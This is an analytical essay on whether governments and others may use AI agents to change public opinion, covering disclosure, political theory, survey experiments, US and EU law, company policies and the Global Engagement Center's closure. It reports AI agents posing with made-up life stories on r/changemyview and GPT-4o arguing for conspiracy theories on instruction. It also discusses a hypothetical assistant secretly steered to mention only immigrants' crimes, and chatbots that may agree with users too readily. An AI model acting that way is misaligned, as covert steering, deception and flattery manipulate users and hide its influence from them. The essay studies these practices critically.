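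Where a campaign puts its disclosure notice matters as much as whether it has one. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes researchers who posted in a community of conspiracy believers who distrust scientists. They identified their accounts as research bots only on the profile page, as a "middle ground" between deception and full disclosure. They concede that some members may not have realised what was happening. The Pentagon-linked sites make a similar compromise by putting the notice on their About pages, because their audience, too, might stop reading if the sponsor's name came first.

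None of the AI experiments here tested that fear by naming a real, unpopular sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew only that "a campaign" had sent the chatbot. A trial could give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign them to be told that it came from the Home Office, that it came from a Muslim charity, or nothing about its sponsor. It could then reveal the true sponsor and ask people whom they still trust. This would measure how much a sponsor gains by hiding and how much it loses if exposed, which governments have so far had to guess.

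## Who may use AI agents to change public opinion

Even if a government knew exactly what it would gain by hiding its role in a campaign and what it would lose if exposed, it would still have to ask whether it may campaign at all. The answer depends on the campaign. Most people don't mind when a health office corrects a rumour under its own name, but few would defend soldiers who posed as Filipinos to discredit a vaccine.

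### The case for speaking up

The best-known defence of state counter-messaging is the political theorist Corey Brettschneider's *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* Brettschneider notes that a democracy lets the Ku Klux Klan speak because it regards all citizens as free and equal, and the Klan uses that freedom to argue that they aren't. Some theorists want the state to stay neutral, and others want it to ban such speech. Brettschneider separates the state's power to punish from its power to speak. He argues that the state should protect the Klan's right to its views and also tell everyone why those views are wrong.

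His reason is that laws are legitimate only if they and the reasons behind them are public. If a court protects a cross-burning at a rally without explaining why, people may mistake the protection for approval. In *Democratic Rhetoric*, Ober likewise looks for a middle ground between an intrusive state and one that leaves hateful speech unanswered.

Brettschneider argues that the state may not threaten or punish people for their beliefs, and that it may condemn only beliefs that are hostile to equal citizenship or can't plausibly be reconciled with it. Opponents of affirmative action, for example, have a plausible idea of equality, so the state shouldn't condemn their view.

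This argument justifies only some counter-messaging. A government could use it to defend answering a post that calls refugees vermin, but not to defend promoting its tax policy. Brettschneider thinks health warnings may be permissible too, but on separate grounds. His argument also concerns what a state owes its own citizens, so it gives the American government no obvious authority to change the opinions of Filipinos, who can't vote it out of office.

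Fox (2016), in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion*, argues that Brettschneider is too permissive about methods of persuasion. In his 2012 book, Brettschneider rules out subliminal techniques, mockery and character assassination, but allows emotion and rhetoric. Fox replies that people make a value their own only when they accept it for reasons, and that a value absorbed from a slogan is easier to lose. He would let the state use emotion only to draw attention to considerations people might otherwise miss.

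A chatbot that relies on facts does fairly well by this standard. But Fox also cites the philosopher George Tsai, who argues that even good reasons can be disrespectful if they leave a person no room to think. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI made a factual claim about every 23 seconds. Few people can weigh evidence that fast. A campaign could answer this objection by making its chatbot write less and inviting people to come back later, though the chatbot would probably persuade fewer of them.

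Another argument would let anyone who knows the truth, not just governments, use AI agents to change public opinion. Someone who avoids a clinic because of a false rumour isn't judging freely, and a true correction helps them judge freely. The correction may be wrong, but honest campaigners can show their sources and publish their mistakes. This argument works better for facts than for values. A health office can find out whether a town's refugees carry diseases, but it can't determine whether the town should take more refugees.

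Advocates also point out that silence leaves the discussion to whoever is willing to lie. That is a good reason for somebody to reply, but it doesn't yet justify replying in large numbers or under false identities. A platform could remove the fake accounts, and a charity could help residents answer in their own names.

### The case against

Critics most often object that AI persuasion is manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, while manipulation gets around their judgement, for instance by exploiting fear or hiding who is speaking. Defenders can reply that DebunkBot worked mainly through facts, and that warning people of its aim made no clear difference. This defends DebunkBot well, but it is a poor defence of a campaign that tests many chatbots and keeps whichever changes the most minds, because the most persuasive chatbot may also be the least accurate.

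A separate objection is that people haven't agreed to be persuaded by AI agents. The users of r/changemyview had agreed to hear arguments, but not from AI agents with made-up life stories. People don't agree to see billboards either, but they can tell that a billboard is an advertisement. An AI personal assistant is more like a doctor, whom people trust to act on their behalf. A doctor who slipped a sponsor's political arguments into consultations would betray that trust even if the arguments were sound.

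A state or company that corrects millions of people also has to decide what is correct. The Pentagon internally described its vaccine campaign as a contest with China, and as a result it spread false claims about a vaccine. Companies have commercial interests and are unelected. Their defenders can fairly say that companies can't avoid judging what is correct, because a chatbot has to say something when a user asks whether vaccines cause autism. But that argument doesn't justify having a chatbot bring up political subjects unprompted.

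The objection that seems hardest to answer concerns a speaker who says only true things. Suppose an assistant with 50 million users is instructed to describe crimes by immigrants accurately whenever crime comes up, and never to mention anyone else's. If this changes the minds of 1% of users, one instruction has persuaded 500,000 people without a false sentence. Newspapers can be just as selective, but their rivals can read them and publish what they left out, whereas no outsider can read all of the assistant's private conversations.

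According to Fox, Brettschneider answers worries about the state's loud voice by arguing that the state does no wrong as long as it doesn't drown out others. That condition is reasonable, but AI makes it harder to meet, because one operator can now write more replies than a town's residents can read and make them look like the residents' own opinions.

### Six tests for a campaign

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any campaign that uses AI:

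- **Openness:** Can the audience see who is paying and what the campaign wants them to believe?
- **Authority:** Does the sponsor have a good claim to address these people on this subject?
- **Accuracy:** Does somebody check the claims, and correct the mistakes where the audience will see it?
- **Reply:** Can people answer back, and can others see what the campaign told them?
- **Exit:** Can people leave without losing something they need?
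- **Equal access:** May opponents use the same tools under the same rules?

Equal access means a platform that lets a ministry run labelled agents should also let the ministry's critics run them. It doesn't require a government to fund its opponents or treat racism as one reasonable opinion among others.

The table applies the tests to the four designs proposed for counter-messaging.

| Test | AI drafts, people send | Chatbot people choose to talk to | Assistant that steers users unasked | Agents that post in public threads |
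|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Passes if the sender names the sponsor and aim | Passes if it states both before the conversation | Fails while the instruction is hidden | Passes only if every post shows both |
| Authority | Depends on the sender | Depends on the sponsor | Weak, because users came for help with something else | Depends on the sponsor, and fails if agents pose as locals |
| Accuracy | A person can check every message | Staff can check only samples | Staff can check only samples, and users don't know there is anything to check | Staff can check samples, and other readers can object |
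| Reply | Good in public, if the sender stays to answer | Users can argue, but outsiders can't see the exchange | Poor, because users may not notice the argument | Good for a single agent, poor for a crowd of them |
| Exit | Easy | Easy | Users have to give up the assistant | Users have to leave the thread or block the agents |
| Equal access | Good, because drafting tools are cheap | Good, if others can run chatbots too | Poor, because one company controls the instruction | Depends on the platform's rules |

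The most important tests are whether a campaign is open and whether it is easy to leave, because people can then protect themselves from many of its other faults. They can't do this when a campaign is hidden, so accuracy alone isn't enough to make it acceptable.

The steering assistant does worst on the tests, but a company could redesign it to ask users whether they want to hear the case against something they have just said, name whoever wrote that case, and accept a refusal. It would then be the kind of chatbot people choose to talk to. Posting agents could pass most of the tests if a single labelled account gave its source and stopped after one reply.

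In theory, having AI agents draft replies for people to approve does best on these tests, but only if people read the drafts. A volunteer who approves 120 replies an hour may be checking very little. Meeting the tests can also make a campaign less persuasive. In the British experiment described earlier, disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect, so an honest campaign may lose to a dishonest one that says the same things.

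### How the public judges it

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked whether people object to the persuasion or to the AI. They registered their predictions in advance, so that they couldn't change them to fit the results, and surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain.

Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that opposed their view. Two features of the description varied at random. The campaign wanted either to inform people or to change their minds, and it used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot to talk to them. Participants then rated the campaign on seven-point scales without talking to anyone. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

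| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Makes me want to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Makes me think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
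| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |

*Not statistically significant.

People seem to dislike persuasion attempts and the use of AI for different reasons. Trying to persuade people made them feel much less free, while using AI had only a small effect on how free they felt. But using AI hurt their opinion of the organisation at least as much as trying to persuade them did. An unplanned analysis supports this, since the use of AI increased agreement that this "is not how campaigns should operate" more than the persuasion attempt did.

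Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected an AI that tries to persuade to be especially unpopular, beyond the sum of the two penalties. They found no sign of this in either country. In Britain, the penalties partly overlapped. The rating of the organisation shows how, because the extra penalty for AI was 0.30 points smaller when the campaign wanted to persuade:

**AI penalty when informing: 0.48 + 0.30/2 = 0.63 points**

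**AI penalty when persuading: 0.48 − 0.30/2 = 0.33 points**

So a British charity that only wants to inform people could lose more goodwill by switching to a chatbot than a campaign that people already resent would. This is awkward for counter-messaging because its defenders often present it as information. But the campaign that used AI to persuade was still the least popular.

Willingness to take part was low everywhere, averaging 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, and AI didn't reduce it. A campaign that counts only conversations could therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

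Participants reacted to a short description, and real conversations might make their reactions more or less favourable. Every campaign also opposed the participant's view on an issue they cared about. This is true of much counter-messaging, since its audience usually disagrees with it, but people might react more favourably to a health office correcting a rumour about a clinic.

### Influence that nobody asked for

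Chatbots can change political views even when nobody tells them to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,088 Americans talked with six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with a model meant to act as a discussion partner, and the rest talked to a model about travel.

The researchers compared the results with deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter properly.

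On average, the chatbots shifted people's opinions in directions similar to the poll results. The link was statistically significant for proposals about both American politics and AI, and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although users liked some much more than others.

This is reassuring, because a model with a strong private agenda would probably have pushed people toward different views. But the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, though they didn't test this.

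The resemblance to deliberative polls is some evidence that the chatbots gave people relevant information, but it does not by itself make their influence legitimate. People respect a deliberative poll mostly because of how it works. Participants know what they have joined, hear from opponents and can question experts on both sides. Hewitt and colleagues similarly caution that the same change of opinion can come about in different ways, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

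The models were similar, so no company's chatbot stood out as a propagandist. But if they all share a mistake, users can't escape it by switching to a competitor. We can learn little from this result about a campaign's chatbot, because its sponsor will have told it which side to take.

### What American law forbids

American law restricts government propaganda mainly through spending rules, and is much stricter about audiences at home than abroad. Congress regularly bans the use of public funds for unauthorised "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" in its spending laws.

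The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interpreted the ban on propaganda in *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency had asked people to lend their social media accounts to a message supporting its clean water policy. In September 2014 the message appeared on 980 accounts at once and may have reached 1.8 million people. GAO called it covert propaganda because it read as the account holders' own opinion and didn't say that the agency had written it.

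The EPA had hidden nothing from the account holders. The EPA (2016) replied that they were more than a channel for the message because they were free to reject or rewrite it. GAO held that readers needed to know that the message came from the EPA. GAO's reasoning would presumably also apply to an agency whose AI agents posted in the names of willing volunteers.

GAO found that another EPA campaign, #DitchtheMyth, was not covert. Its messages offered short corrections of false claims about the policy and carried the agency's account name. Under this rule, an American agency can therefore debunk false claims openly at home, but it can't hide its authorship even when its messages are accurate. *A Fish Out of Water*, a law review article, argues that checking only for hidden authorship is not enough now that agencies use social media.

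A second restriction dates from the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which governs information programmes for foreigners. The U.S. Code still forbids the State Department and the US Agency for Global Media to spend money from these programmes on influencing American opinion. Since 2013, however, they may publish material that Americans will also see. PolitiFact points out that Congress amended the act without repealing it, although many people believe the 2013 change legalised domestic propaganda. Republican members of Congress have proposed restoring the older, stricter ban. They include Senator Mike Lee, in *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda* (2025), and, according to Capitol Releases, Thomas Massie.

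The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve a covert action in writing and report it to Congress, and it bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The ban has two large gaps. It covers only intended influence, so it allows messages that Americans come across by accident, which is hard to avoid online. The definition of covert action also leaves out "traditional" military activities, so a Pentagon influence campaign may not count as one, although a separate law bars the Pentagon from propaganda at home.

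These rules do not protect foreigners from American persuasion, and they do not apply to companies, parties or charities. Some state laws cover a few of these cases. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to try to influence a vote with a bot that hides that it is a bot. That law would usually not cover a bot that argues about a vaccine rumour.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act covers both private and public campaigns. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. But the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

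Few counter-messaging campaigns would meet all these conditions. The chatbot that argued about basic income did so covertly, but it barely changed anyone's view, and it would be hard to show that it harmed them. A secret campaign against a working vaccine during a pandemic would be much more likely to meet the conditions. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could run such a campaign without breaking the act.

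Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the article took effect in August 2026, even though the EU has postponed penalties under the act's rules for "high-risk" systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026).

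The article also requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. This text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a charity that checks its AI-drafted replies can usually post them unlabelled. Developers must also mark their models' output in a form that software can detect. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of a marking duty and two further bans. The later date for marking appears to be the end of a grace period for systems already on the market in August.

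For persuasion, the main weakness of Article 50 is that it doesn't require a chatbot to reveal who is paying for it or what it is meant to make people believe, only that it is an AI. Judging by the experiments with labels, European law requires the disclosure that reduces a campaign's persuasiveness least.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, does require a label naming the sponsor. It covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote or a law, so it would not normally cover a campaign against a rumour about a clinic.

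### What AI companies forbid

For campaigns in between, the rules of the company that supplies the model may matter most. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows ordinary persuasive writing about politics but not content designed to manipulate particular people or groups. Anthropic used to forbid all campaign and lobbying content, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

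These policies would allow a charity to use AI to draft an honest reply to a false claim, but would forbid a network of fake residents, whichever side it supported. Many cases between these two are harder to classify. For example, OpenAI's ban on campaigning could cover a ministry's chatbot that defends an immigration law, but the ministry might call the chatbot public information.

Enforcement is harder still, because a company can see what its customers ask for but often not where the text ends up. Marking the text may help, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text written by its model Claude. But a mark that shows which model wrote a message doesn't show who ordered it. Safeguards inside the models don't always work either, since the standard version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.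 Anyone who downloads an open model can also ignore the policies.

Company rules also do little to restrain the company itself. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own, for example by leaving out relevant facts. This is the right rule for the assistant that mentions only immigrants' crimes, but OpenAI can change it at any time, and users can't easily check whether OpenAI is following it.

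### How the Global Engagement Center lost its mandate

A campaign can be legal and still lose the political support it needs. In 2016, the State Department's Global Engagement Center replaced the office behind "Think Again Turn Away". Congress soon widened its task from terrorist propaganda to disinformation by foreign states. By 2024 it had about 120 staff and an annual budget of $61 million. Its defenders could cite work such as exposing a Russian campaign that spread health rumours in Africa.

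Most of the trouble came from work the center paid others to do. In 2021 it gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites so that advertisers can avoid the worst. The next year the organisation published a list of the ten American news sites it considered riskiest, most of them conservative or libertarian. The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, revealed the funding in February 2023. The State Department replied that its money had been for work on foreign disinformation.

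That may well be true, but it didn't reassure the sites on the list, which had lost or stood to lose advertising because of an organisation their own government had supported. In December 2023 two of them, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, joined the state of Texas in suing the State Department. Elon Musk had already called the center the worst offender in government censorship.

The courts gave the critics less support than Congress did. In a different case, about pressure on social media companies, a federal appeals court found insufficient evidence in 2023 that State Department officials had coerced the platforms. As far as the judges could tell, the officials had only told the platforms about foreign propagandists' methods. But the center needed Congress to renew its authority, and Republicans resisted. A last attempt to extend it was dropped from a spending bill, and the center closed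 in December 2024.

The State Department moved some of the work to a smaller office. Marco Rubio closed that office too in April 2025, saying that it had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". The office's defenders thought closing it would help Russia and China.

Critics cared about whom the center was really working against, and rarely disputed whether its messages worked. Judged by the six tests, its weak points were authority and reply. It had a mandate to answer foreign states, but its money had gone to an organisation that also rated American newspapers, and those newspapers had no obvious way to contest the ratings before advertisers acted on them. The center could have published its grants prominently and refused to fund anyone who rated domestic media. This might not have saved it, since some of its opponents distrusted the whole idea,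 but they would have lost their best example.

Its opponents did not reject counter-messaging itself, either. Eleven months after closing the successor office, Rubio signed the cable that told embassies to counter anti-American propaganda. Americans will also be able to read much of what the embassies post on X, and those who distrust this administration have the same reason to ask whether the posts are really meant for foreigners.
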